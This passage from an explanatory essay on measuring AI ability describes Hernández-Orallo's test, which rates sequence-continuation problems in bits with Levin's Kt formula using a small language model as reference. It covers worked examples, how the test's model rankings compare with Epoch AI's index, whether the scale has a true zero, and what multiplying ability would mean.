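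A score of 11.2 SDs also doesn't measure what the AI could do with its skill. Greenblatt points out that the best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than average ones, which suggests that even better researchers would achieve still more. In other fields, being far better than the best person may make little practical difference. In noughts and crosses, for example, a child who plays carefully can draw against a perfect player.

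### Difficulty in bits

All these yardsticks use people as a reference, and most of them fail when no person can do the task. In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a test that measures a problem's difficulty without needing anyone to solve it. The measure, Leonid Levin's *Kt*, is the logarithm of 2^ℓ × *t*, which is roughly the most steps that Levin's universal search needs when a program ℓ bits long solves the problem in *t* steps:

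Kt = the smallest value of ℓ + log₂(*t*),

where we look for the smallest value among all the programs that solve the problem. Suppose one such program is 40 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, its total is 50 bits. Another is only 30 bits long but runs for 2²⁵ steps, about 34 million, so its total is 55. If no other program does better, the problem's difficulty is 50 bits.

The task in Hernández-Orallo's test is to give the next five terms of a sequence. A small language model, Qwen3-14B, serves as the computer, and the programs it runs are hints in ordinary English. A hint's length is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to its words given the start of the sequence, so a natural hint has fewer bits than a strange one. The number of steps is the number of tokens the model generates before it finishes.

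One sequence, which begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday", cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 terms shown include only four tastes, and without a hint Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" when it should have continued with "umami". The hint "basic tastes", which is 30.8 bits long, didn't help. The hint "5 basic tastes", at 31.6 bits, worked after the model had written 1,184 tokens. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,184, which is 10.2, to the length of that hint gives the sequence a difficulty of 41.8 bits.

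Some sequences mostly require *retrievals*, which means recalling lists such as the days of the week. Others require *transformations*, such as reversing words or doing arithmetic on them. The hardest combine several of these operations. In one sequence with a difficulty of 303 bits, each term is the color of a snooker ball followed by a number. The solver finds the number by multiplying the ball's value by its position, squaring the result, adding up the digits, adding the position, reversing the digits and halving the answer if it is even. The tested models usually got the colors right, but none got the numbers right.

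Because it starts from the answer, a weak model can set problems that strong ones fail. Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented the rules first and then wrote out sequences that followed them. Hernández-Orallo discarded any sequence that a second, equally simple rule could continue differently. For example, after "a, b, b, c, c" the next letter could be "c", if each letter appears once more than the last, or "d", if every letter after the first appears twice. Of the 151 sequences, 51 passed all the checks, one of which was that Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence when given some hint.

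Hernández-Orallo then gave these sequences to twelve models. The models succeeded less often on harder sequences (a correlation of −0.79). A model's ability is the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch AI's index, the ranking by ability correlated at +0.76 with the index's ranking. That is good agreement for a test made entirely of sequences, although with only ten models, chance could have strongly affected the result.

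The first correlation is weaker evidence for Levin's formula than it seems. Using only the length of the hint, without the time, gives a correlation of −0.78. Counting the characters in the full description that scores lowest on the formula gives −0.70. Hernández-Orallo accepts that time made little difference at these difficulties and expects it to matter more for tasks that need much longer reasoning.

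The meaning of doubling depends on whether we count bits or steps.

| Difficulty | Compared with 50 bits | Most steps the search could need | Compared with 50 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 1 | about 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 63.3 bits | 1.27 times | about 10¹⁹ | 10,000 times |
| 100 bits | 2 times | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹⁵ times |
| 200 bits | 4 times | about 10⁶⁰ | about 10⁴⁵ times |

Going from 50 to 100 bits doubles the difficulty but multiplies the search required by about 10¹⁵, while multiplying the search by 10,000 adds only 13.3 bits. If "10,000 times smarter" meant solving problems that need 10,000 times as much search, a model at 150 bits would only have to reach about 163 bits to become 10,000 times smarter.

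Real models already differ by far more than that. The fitted curves give GPT-5.6 Sol an ability of about 160 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 77. GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.1 times as able if we compare bits, and about 10²⁵ times as able if we compare steps of search. It can't have carried out even 10²⁵ steps, let alone the 10⁴⁸ that correspond to 160 bits. The search tries programs blindly, which a model doesn't need to do if it recognizes the days of the week.

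Hernández-Orallo claims that bits measure ability on a ratio scale, and tested this by repeating the measurements with two other reference models. If the scale has a true zero, changing the reference model should only change the unit. As predicted, using a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, made every ability about 1.46 times as large, and the best-fitting line between the old and new values passed close to zero. Phi-4-reasoning gave about the same abilities as the original reference model.

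This is better evidence for a ratio scale of ability than the other yardsticks provide, but it comes from twelve models, and the line's position near zero depends heavily on two that scored close to zero. Without them, the result is still consistent with a common zero but much less certain. The proportions also hold only on average. One sequence had a difficulty of 50 bits when Qwen3-14B was the reference, 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning. All three references are language models trained on similar text. Legg and Hutter's measure gives strange results only when the reference machine is very different from the usual ones, and nobody has tested such a different reference here.

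Zero on this scale represents what a small language model can already do, since a sequence scores close to zero bits when the reference model continues it at once without a hint. Someone at zero would still know the alphabet, the months and a good deal of arithmetic.

If we accept the scale, changing the reference model preserves the ratio between two systems' abilities in bits but changes the ratio between their amounts of search. Suppose one system is 50 bits ahead of another when Qwen3-14B is the reference model. With Qwen3-8B, the lead becomes about 73 bits. The ratio of bits stays the same, but the ratio of search rises from about 10¹⁵ to about 10²².

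Hernández-Orallo didn't test any people, so nobody knows how many bits a human would score. If a human scored 100 bits, a machine 10,000 times as able would score a million. It would have to infer from a sequence a rule containing as much information as a 170,000-word book, at roughly one bit per character of English.
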